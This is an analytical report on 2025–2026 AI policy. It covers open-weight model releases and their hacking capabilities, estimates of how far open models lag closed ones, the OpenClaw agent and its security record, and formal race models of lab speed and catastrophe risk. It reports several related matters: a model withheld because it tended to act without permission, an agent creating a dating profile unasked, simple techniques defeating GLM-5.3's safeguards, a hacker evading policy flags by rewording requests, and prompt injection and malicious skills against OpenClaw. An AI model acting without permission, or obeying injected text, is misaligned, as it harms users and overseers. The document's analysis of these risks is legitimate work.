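The effect on OpenAI's policy is easier to see. On 31 January Altman told Reddit users he thought the company had been on the "wrong side of history" over open models. It had not published the weights of a large language model since GPT-2 in 2019. At the end of March he announced an open-weight reasoning model for the coming months, then postponed it twice. He first delayed it in June because the research team had found something he thought was worth waiting for. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he delayed it again, saying OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas because nobody can pull weights back once they are out.

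OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August, about three weeks later than Altman had said it would. OpenAI had trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve. It reported that even this version fell short of OpenAI's "high" risk threshold.

The delay probably did OpenAI little harm. Artificial Analysis ranked the model above o3-mini but below DeepSeek's updated R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, in a comment quoted by Willison (2025). GPT-5, which OpenAI sold without releasing its weights, came out two days after the open model and scored about nine points higher on Epoch AI's scale. OpenAI had returned to open weights with a model that was unlikely to take many customers from its main product.

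### Chinese developers hold something back

Open developers in China also began to delay releases over safety. On 14 August 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners tested the model during the delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence.

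GLM-5.3 did not have strong safeguards after two weeks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but anyone can download the model and repeat the experiment.

Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, tried to remove some of the hacking skill itself. It made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its apps and its paid service for developers on 23 October. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it promised to publish the weights by 4 November, and it did. Before publishing them, it removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1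 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, welcomed the company's frankness but pointed out that outsiders could not check its figures until the weights were available. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the model on simulated company networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5 on three of them, though neither completed the hardest. Mythos 5 is one of the two models that the US Commerce Department forced offline in June. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

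So Moonshot's cut lowered the model's score, but not enough to keep it below a level that had alarmed Washington five months earlier. The cut still matters because Moonshot, which has an open-weight business, accepted a lower score after telling customers that the model rivals the best closed ones.

The twelve days between the launch and the release of the weights were also useful, because outsiders could test the hosted version while Moonshot could still change its plans. Governments had used the same interval in July, when the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 27 July as the planned date for the weights. The agencies were therefore reviewing a Chinese open-weight model before its planned release, although neither could have stopped it.

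Alibaba went further and kept the weights of Qwen4-Max. Bloomberg reported that the company launched the model in mid-November 2026 and said it rivalled those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but customers can use it only through Alibaba. The company had done the same in September 2025 with Qwen3-Max, which Epoch AI lists as available only as a hosted service. The most likely reason is money, because a company that publishes its best model has to compete with every other firm that hosts it. Keeping the weights also means Alibaba can still correct or withdraw Qwen4-Max, which Moonshot can no longer do with Kimi.

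### How far behind open models are

Recent estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones range from about two months to ten. Most researchers take an open model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it, but they use different tests and measure the lag to different dates.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares open and closed models using a general index built by Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. Epoch AI makes the same kind of comparison with its Capabilities Index. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 separate benchmarks and, for each, measures the time between a closed model passing a given score and an open one doing so.

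Three estimates cover hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers both hacking and general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* relies on a version of Epoch's index made from cybersecurity tests.

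| Source and date | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out; 93 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI, first half of 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models*, spring 2026 | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests; 8 to 10 on private ones |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability and hacking | About 6 months in general; about 4 in hacking |
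| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the spread comes from timing, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Barry's figure is GLM-5.3's lag as of October. When Z.ai published the weights around the end of August, the same scores would have put the model four to six months behind, close to AISI's range. In December AISI judged that the gap was broadly unchanged.

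The difference between public and private tests is harder to dismiss. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and *How far behind are open models* suggests that open developers do this more. It says the gap on real work is probably larger still, but it also lists biases in the other direction. For example, researchers often run open models through outside hosting companies to protect private questions, and a badly configured host can lower a score.

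There is also little evidence that the gap will close soon. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a trend line for one general index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He didn't believe the projection, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days by Raschka's measure.

These figures all measure the lag from the public release of a closed model. Raschka notes that labs may have had equally good models privately for some time before that, so the lag behind what labs use themselves may be longer. The lag depends on the best open developers continuing to publish. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. If the leading Chinese companies all followed Alibaba's example, the lag on Raschka's measure would roughly double.

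### How much time a delay can buy

Suppose a closed lab has a new capability ready today but withholds it for D months, and open developers would match it on their own in L months. The public gets the capability from whoever releases it first, so the lab can delay public access by at most D or L months, whichever is shorter.

If L is four months, withholding a capability for one month delays its wider availability by one month, but withholding it for six delays it by only four. A 30-day government review is shorter than even the lowest estimate in the table, so open models do not make it pointless. They could, however, make much of a pause of several years ineffective, and Holden Karnofsky thought Anthropic might have needed a pause that long.

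The limit is an upper bound because another closed lab may release a similar model first. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI found that GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). By that measure, Anthropic's limited release kept the capability from the public for about two weeks.

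GPT-5.5 had safeguards, though, and OpenAI could monitor its use. According to Fasano and colleagues, the first comparable model without meaningful safeguards was GLM-5.3, which came nearly five months after Mythos Preview. In that time, defenders with access to Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This left fewer flaws for attackers who had to wait for an open model. But finding a flaw doesn't fix it, and a hospital that rarely updates its computers may still be exposed.

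Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that such restraint is futile. Writing in June, while Anthropic's models were offline, he called the attempt to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He thinks governments should put less effort into export bans and more into securing government and company systems. His best evidence is a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than a thousand sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations of their makers' policies, and the hacker got past those by rewording his requests. Uren expects that the hacker could now do as well with an open model on his own computer.

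Uren is probably right that criminals will eventually have every capability that closed labs have today. But securing a country's computers takes time, and a delay provides some. AISI treats the lag as a period in which defenders can prepare. Uren's argument counts against restraint if nobody uses the time to prepare, or if the restraint continues long after open models have caught up.

### When open developers learn from closed models

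The calculation so far assumes that open developers progress at the same rate whatever closed labs do. But they may learn from closed models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers cannot distil a model they cannot use, so a closed lab that withholds a model may also slow open developers.

Suppose a closed lab releases a capability D months after it is ready. Open developers need C months from the release to copy it, or S months from the day it is ready to work it out alone. The open version then appears D + C months or S months after that day, whichever is sooner. The table uses invented figures of four months for C and nine for S. With no delay, the open model is four months behind, as in the simpler calculation.

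| Closed lab withholds for | Kept from the public if L is always 4 months | Kept from the public if open developers can copy | Open version appears after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0 months | 0 months | 4 months |
| 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | 4 months | 9 months | 9 months |

Under these assumptions, a six-month delay keeps the capability from the public for six months and postpones the open version by five. The measured lag would then understate how much time a lab can gain by withholding a model, because researchers measure it when closed labs do release their models. But all the leading labs would have to hold back, because if one released the capability after a month, imitators could copy that version.

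It is uncertain how much larger S is than L in reality. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker than American models at exploiting software flaws. Closed labs block many of their models' answers about hacking, so a developer imitating those models has few such answers to train on.

Later models weaken that explanation. Only about three months after K3's launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent where K3 had scored 33. Moonshot AI credits the new model's gains in every field to much more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Axios reported that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. Neither method requires answers from a rival's model. GLM-5.3 also came close to Mythos Preview's performance after roughly the usual lag, even though Mythos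 Preview never went on general sale.

This suggests that withholding a model delays imitators only briefly in hacking, where a computer can check automatically whether an attack worked. It doesn't prove that withholding has no effect, because Z.ai may have learned something from GPT-5.5 or other public models. Copying may matter more for skills that are harder to check.

### Access without permission, release without recall

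The first argument for open weights is access. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the organisation's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal. None of them needed permission. A company that runs an open-weight model itself can also keep its data private, and no supplier can alter or retire the model. Fable 5's customers lost access to it overnight in June, which could not happen to a company running Kimi on its own machines.

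This independence has practical limits. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a phone or an ordinary office computer, so most people who use a model of that size must still rent it, though they can choose among several hosts. The developer also controls access until it publishes the weights, as Alibaba's customers have found.

Open weights also allow closer scrutiny. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings and test it for as long as they like, whereas METR had only ten business days with one of Anthropic's models. But weights don't show how a developer made the model. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Outsiders can measure how well Kimi K3.1 Pro hacks, but they have to trust Moonshot about what the company removed.

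The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that the developer cannot undo a mistake. A closed lab can monitor its users, ban some of them, repair a filter or withdraw the model, and AISI points out that a developer loses these options when it publishes the weights. Users can also train away any refusals the developer built in, though sometimes they don't need to. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hazardous hacking and biology tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

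Defenders of openness can rightly say that closed safeguards also fail, as Uren's hacker showed, and that open models help people protect their systems, which even Fasano and colleagues accept. But a closed lab that discovers a failure can act on it, as Anthropic did with Fable's filters in June. If Z.ai releases a better-protected GLM, the old copies will still work. The same is true of other software that people can copy freely, such as OpenClaw, an AI agent released by one developer.

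This makes the last few weeks before an open release matter more than the same weeks before a closed one. OpenAI took about three weeks for gpt-oss and Z.ai took two for GLM-5.3, and each developer decided how long was enough. Krikorian writes that American officials considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have done little to stop a company in Beijing from publishing its weights there. In theory, openness might weaken the incentive to race, since a lead is worth less if everyone can copy it.

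## OpenClaw, an AI agent released by one developer

On 24 November 2025 Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had built and left a software company, put a weekend project online that connected WhatsApp to an AI model. A week later, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a "code red" memo to delay their own work on autonomous agents. By the end of January 2026 Steinberger's program, which no AI company had decided to launch, was called OpenClaw and could read its users' email, operate their computers and keep working while they slept.

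### From weekend project to 247,000 stars

Steinberger first called the software Warelay, short for WhatsApp Relay. He renamed it CLAWDIS in December and Clawdbot on 2 January. "Clawd" was a pun on Claude, and Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider, so he switched to Moltbot on 27 January and to OpenClaw three days later. Announcing the last change on the OpenClaw blog, he reported 2 million visitors in one week and more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, where programmers share code. By 2 March the project had 247,000 stars. Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, brought it further attention.

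A GitHub star is a bookmark that takes one click to add. Datawhale's *OpenClaw*, a Chinese tutorial, notes that the project had overtaken Linux in stars. Linux runs most of the world's servers, so stars measure attention better than use. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies AI agents, cites reports of about 500,000 OpenClaw installations that anyone could reach over the internet. That figure is closer to a measure of use, though it leaves out private installations and may include abandoned ones.

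Siegler (2026) says in *The AI Assistant Wars* that the early enthusiasm for OpenClaw had died down months before September. The project's volunteers kept working and released version 2.0 on 30 August.

### A program without a model

OpenClaw is a free program with no AI model of its own. It runs on the user's computer or a rented server and passes messages between a chat app, a model, and the user's files and accounts.

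When a user asks OpenClaw on WhatsApp to move a dentist's appointment, OpenClaw sends the request to a model such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, together with a list of actions the program can perform. The model picks one, perhaps searching the user's email for the dentist's address. The program runs the search and returns the result to the model, which picks the next action. This repeats until the model indicates that the task is finished. Users can also leave standing instructions so that the agent starts work without a message. For unfamiliar tasks, they can install "skills", which are folders of instructions that anyone can write and share.

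Binns (2026), in *OpenClaw and Moltbook*, thinks OpenClaw feels newer than it is, and he has a point. The models were already on sale, and programmers had been connecting them to other software for years. But the labs had been more careful about permission. When OpenAI released its agent Operator in January 2025, it gave the model a browser on OpenAI's own computers and had it ask before sending an email or placing an order. Steinberger's OpenClaw ran on the user's machine with the user's passwords, and could act without asking if the user allowed it.

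OpenClaw's release did not depend on any lab's release schedule. A lab could have blocked OpenClaw's requests, but by the time any lab had a reason to, OpenClaw already worked with several companies' models. From 30 January it also supported Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can download. A government review of each new model before release would probably have missed OpenClaw too. Reviewers can test how a model behaves with broad permissions, but they cannot know which permissions an outside developer's program will give it a year later.

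### What users were exposed to

The danger was publicly known. At OpenAI's developer conference in October 2025, Willison saw a demonstration of agents connected to private data and called it a "lethal trifecta" problem. He uses the phrase for an agent that can see private data, read text written by strangers and send information out. A stranger can hide an instruction in an email or web page, and the agent may follow it, which programmers call prompt injection. Steinberger told his users in January that nobody in the industry had solved the problem. One of the project's maintainers, known as Shadow, warned people who could not use a command line not to use OpenClaw.

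Many people ignored such advice. According to *ASTELD*, public trackers listed more than 100 security advisories within five months of OpenClaw's sudden popularity. Over 30,000 of the exposed installations had material security risks, and attackers could break into more than 15,000 through known flaws. That is about 3 per cent of the installations, but each may hold someone's passwords and correspondence.

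*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 113 of 205 test attacks on a variant called QClaw succeeded, or 55 per cent. QClaw was particularly bad at protecting passwords and at stopping data from leaving the computer. The overall rate depends on which attacks the researchers chose, so it does not measure an ordinary user's chance of being hacked.

Attackers could also get in through shared skills. Cisco's researchers tested one that sent data out without the user's knowledge. Checking skills in advance is difficult. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) compared three scanning tools and found that more than 80 per cent of the skills flagged as malicious were flagged by only one tool, and just 0.69 per cent by all three. Either the scanners miss most malicious skills or they raise many false alarms, and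 a user with one scanner cannot tell which.

An agent can also cause trouble without an attacker. Jack Luo, a computer science student, told his agent to explore what it could do, and later discovered that it had made him a profile on a dating site and was screening matches.

These figures count weaknesses and staged attacks, so they give little indication of how many people lost data or money. They suggest, however, that the labs had good reasons to go slowly with permissions. Steinberger first responded with a release containing 34 security changes, and more followed, but these can help only users who install them. The Register's review of version 2.0 found that OpenClaw still stored passwords unencrypted and left its isolation feature off by default. In November, Perry (2026) was still warning companies about the agent in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security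 teams*.

### China restricts it and subsidises it

*How Long Will Your Claw Be Open?* (Battelle, 2026) recounts that running an OpenClaw agent became known in China as "raising lobsters", after the software's lobster mascot. Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on OpenClaw. In March 2026 the central authorities restricted its use at government agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing leaks and unauthorised deletion of data. At about the same time, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced measures, including subsidies, to build an industry around OpenClaw.

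The two policies are less contradictory than they look, because a ministry can keep risky software off its own computers and still want local companies to sell it. The State Council's adoption targets also gave local officials a reason to encourage its use. The restrictions came about six weeks after the software had become famous. The code was already public by then, so they affected where people could use it, not whether they could get it.

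Microsoft changed its position in a similar way. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February. By May the company was testing ClawPilot, a desktop product based on OpenClaw, with its own staff.

### OpenAI hires the developer

In mid-February, less than three months after his first version, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reports that OpenClaw would move to an independent foundation and stay open source, with OpenAI's continued support. The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents* reports that Altman expected Steinberger's work on personal agents to quickly become a core part of OpenAI's products.

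Steinberger wanted to build "an agent that even my mum can use". In the post quoted in *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026), he said this would require much more thought about safety, and access to the newest models and research. OpenAI could offer both and was already sponsoring OpenClaw, according to MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI*.

OpenAI launched always-on assistants called dots on 29 September. Each dot works on a computer in OpenAI's data centres and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, but it asks for approval before sensitive actions, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. OpenAI first offered dots on some of its more expensive plans, then extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on 2 December. The dots used GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had held back the newer GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns less than a day before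 the launch, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). The newer model tended to continue without permission, which would have been a particular problem in an always-on agent.

### Which assistants were responses to OpenClaw?

Many companies released personal assistants in 2026, but some of these may have been planned before OpenClaw existed. Battelle wrote at the end of 2024 that Google, Apple, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were all trying to build such agents. In October 2025, a month before Steinberger's first version, Altman described a move to "systems that you can ask to do anything for you", according to VentureBeat. A product therefore counts as a response to OpenClaw only if something besides its release date connects the two.

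| Product | Connection to OpenClaw | Was it a response? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's NemoClaw | Adds security to OpenClaw | Yes |
| Tencent's and Z.ai's services | Based on OpenClaw | Yes |
| Microsoft's ClawPilot | Based on OpenClaw | Yes |
| OpenAI's dots | OpenAI hired Steinberger to work on personal agents | Partly; the aim was older |
| Meta's Muse | A commentator's comparison | Unclear |
| Anthropic's Claude Duet | Similar kind of product | Not established |
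| Apple's new Siri | Similar kind of product | No; Apple had promised a Siri that acts across apps in June 2024 |

The evidence about Meta is thin. *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?* (ClawBeat, 2026), an AI-generated summary of a column by Siegler, relays a description of Meta's Project Hatch as "OpenClaw for Normies", which doesn't show why Meta built it. *ChatGPT dots, Claude Duet and Meta Muse work while you sleep* (Komando, 2026) is a consumer guide to dots, Muse and Anthropic's Duet.

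OpenAI announced the aim in October 2025, postponed its work on agents in December, and hired Steinberger in February, when OpenClaw was at the height of its fame. OpenClaw probably moved agents back up OpenAI's list of priorities. It explains the September launch of dots less well, because OpenAI had other reasons for it. *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) presents dots as a rival to Meta's popular assistant, and OpenAI launched them at its annual developer conference, where it would have wanted something new to show anyway. Without an earlier schedule for dots, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether Steinberger's success brought the launch forward, or by how much.

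### What an independent developer still needs

Twice before, leading labs had limited access to a model and outsiders had moved faster. In August 2022 the start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, while OpenAI still had a waiting list for its own, DALL·E 2. OpenAI dropped the list five weeks later, crediting better safety systems, though it must have known about the competition. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on the message board 4chan. Within days a programmer, Georgi Gerganov, had the smallest version running on a MacBook.

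In both cases a company had paid for the training. Stability's chief executive said the computing for Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000, and Meta trained its largest LLaMA on 2,048 specialised chips. Gerganov and Steinberger could change who used a model and what they used it for, but neither could have trained one of that quality alone.

By the end of January, OpenClaw had grown beyond what Steinberger could maintain, and he was looking for ways to pay other people to work on it. Its users also needed a model, and the supplier of that model can raise the price or change the terms. In September, OpenAI began letting subscribers use their ChatGPT plans inside other companies' apps, starting with about 15 partners, according to *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026). A developer outside such a scheme has to ask customers to pay for the model separately.

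Computing can cost far more than a hobbyist could afford. In October Steinberger said he had used $10 million worth of tokens in a month, and OpenAI was paying (Cawley, 2026, *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*). Most OpenClaw users spend far less, but an independent developer who wanted to experiment on the same scale would need a sponsor, and the most likely sponsors are the companies whose caution the developer might want to avoid.

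The labs kept more control over OpenClaw than Meta kept over LLaMA. Meta could do nothing about copies of its weights, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic can refuse requests from a program they consider dangerous. A user they turned away could connect OpenClaw to Kimi or DeepSeek instead, but would usually get a somewhat weaker model.

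## What race models and an experiment predict about speed

An economist can remove rivals from a mathematical model and calculate how much the remaining developers slow down. In reality, no one can repeat December 2025 without Gemini 3 to see when OpenAI would have released GPT-5.2. In most existing models, competing developers go faster than they would if they decided together. The models differ on whether companies could slow down without a government's help, and on whether it is good for them to see each other's progress.

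The simplest race has two developers, a prize for the first to finish, and a danger to both that grows if they hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) gave an early formal version. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its project succeeds instead of causing a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

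If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(e × n), or 1 if that is lower. With two teams, and μ and e both equal to 1, each chooses one half, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the risk is 80 per cent. With two teams and half the enmity (e = 0.5), each chooses complete safety.

Knowing about skill makes this race more dangerous. The risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent when each of the two teams knows its own skill, because a team that knows it is weak takes more chances with safety. The risk is also 67 per cent when both teams know each other's skill as well, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

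### A race with a calendar

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose how careful to be, but the model has no dates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds them. It follows three labs through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and research into more capable models. It chooses the share for capability research once and keeps to it. At full speed, a lab uses 50 per cent of its computing power for capability research and 5 per cent for safety, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

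Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling the computing used for research only doubles its pace. If a lab spends x per cent of its computing on research, its takeoff period of T months then follows from this formula:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

The bracket is always 1.83. At 50 per cent, the square root is 1 and T is 18 months. At 25 per cent, the square root is 1.41, the right-hand side is 3.59, and T is 22.1 months. Halving research's share of computing therefore delays arrival by only four months, because a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. For T to reach 69 months, a lab would have to cut research to 0.06 per cent of its computing.

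Gan models the danger as a hazard rate, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. Using a capable model adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with every gain in capability. Safety research reduces both risks, and a year of it at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36 per cent of what it would have been. A delay therefore lets labs reach each stage with more knowledge but exposes them to its risks for longer. Gan calls the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay the "value of a month". If safety research taught the labs nothing, this value would be negative, and even labs that decided together would not slow down.

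The labs also compete for a commercial prize. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5, so a lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three were level.

A lab accepts another month of delay only if the value of that month exceeds what the delay costs. For three labs deciding together, the only cost is waiting longer for their profits, which Gan puts at 0.25 per cent a month. The threshold rises to 0.75 per cent for a lab deciding alone, because a catastrophe would destroy all three businesses but the lab counts only the loss of its own. The chance of losing the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points, for a total of about 8.3 per cent, or 33 times the group's threshold.

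| Arrangement | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
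| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the 50 per cent. He then made the contest for the prize just strong enough for racing labs to choose that share. The model predicts only how much the other rows differ from the first.

The common rule in the third row is also far stricter than the term "speed limit" suggests, because it nearly stops capability research for almost six years. A rule allowed to delay arrival by at most a year still leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

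In his abstract, Gan attributes over 90 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule to the contest for the prize, but that figure depends on removing the contest first. If he first makes each lab count all the damage its research might do, removing the contest accounts for only 39 per cent. Each problem makes the other worse, so no single percentage measures the contest's share.

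### One lab's restraint and a common rule

Suppose one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06 per cent on its own. Its rivals slow down too, but only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This is 27 per cent of the reduction from applying the same limit to all three labs. A milder cut by one lab achieves a similar share. If one lab cuts its research to 10 per cent, the risk falls to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three must do the same.

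The lab that holds back finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to roughly 1 per cent under Gan's contest formula.

These results support part of Anthropic's case for dropping its promise to pause alone, because the pausing lab sacrifices a lot and most of the danger remains. But Anthropic also argued that the world could end up less safe if it stopped, and in Gan's model the risk goes down. The model treats all labs as equally careful, whereas Anthropic's argument concerns a careful lab that hands the lead to careless ones. Anyone who doubts that Anthropic is much more careful than its rivals has less reason to accept this second argument.

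Whether the rivals slow down depends on how large the prize is compared with the business a lab keeps if it loses. If the prize were smaller than Gan assumes, one lab slowing slightly would make the other two speed up.

### More labs, full openness and the White House Accord

Each lab becomes harder to slow down as more labs join the race. With two labs, the value of a month has to reach 5.0 per cent before one of them will accept the delay. That threshold rises to 8.3 per cent with three labs and 10.6 per cent with four, because each lab has more competitors to take the prize from and its own business is a smaller part of what a catastrophe would destroy. These calculations assume that a new lab brings its own computing but does not add to the industry's danger at a given research share. If Gan instead assumes that every lab adds its own danger, labs may do less research as their number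 grows, but the total risk still rises in all the cases he calculated, from one lab to five.

Gan's most surprising result is that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace the common rule would set, even without the rule. No lab could get ahead, so going faster would no longer help a lab win the prize. The labs would also share a single frontier, so extra research by one of three labs would bring everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as if all three had done it, and would add a third as much danger. Each lab would therefore weigh speed against danger as the group would.

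The open-weight releases of 2025 and 2026 were very different from this. Gan acknowledges that real releases come with a lag, that labs keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever a lab publishes. A Chinese company that publishes a model two months behind the leaders does not stop them from racing each other.

The White House Accord, in which AI companies promised safety controls and audits, sets no rule on research shares, so the labs in Gan's model race as before. Audits could still lower the risk by making labs work harder on safety. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, it would be 4.1 per cent. Labs in the model also offset part of any safety gain by going faster. If safety research becomes a quarter more productive, the risk falls to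 63 per cent at an unchanged speed, but the labs speed up and it ends at 66 per cent.

### When two companies can pace each other

In Gan's model, a voluntary promise to slow down would not last because labs choose a speed once and cannot react to each other. Real companies can watch their competitors and change course. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why such an agreement should be so hard to get.

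*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment, from a full stop (0) to the maximum (1). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. A disaster that would end both businesses is possible only if either company's capability exceeds the level that safety knowledge can handle. A company's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

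When both companies pace, each advances at speed g instead of the full speed of 1 and loses (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth, because its rival's slowness makes up for part of the loss. A company that slows down while its rival races loses (1 − g)α. The outcome depends on how these two losses compare with the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh model as a constant rate.

| Danger of racing | What the companies can sustain |
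|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two costs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing regardless of what happens |

In one example, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the two costs are 0.5 and 1, and the danger is 0.9. A company with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races. This 1.5 per cent difference is enough to keep both companies racing, though both would earn more if they both paced. Each company races if it expects the other to race, and paces if it expects the other to pace. They can also keep each other pacing if each threatens to race permanently once the other speeds up.

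So companies can sometimes slow down without a government making them, but only if they fear for their own survival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 harmed other organisations but left OpenAI in business, and a danger of that kind gives a company much less reason to slow down.

Faster safety research makes it easier for companies to keep pace with it rather than race ahead, mainly because they give up less speed by doing so. Patience also helps, because the worst dangers of a race come late.

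### Hidden models make cheating easier

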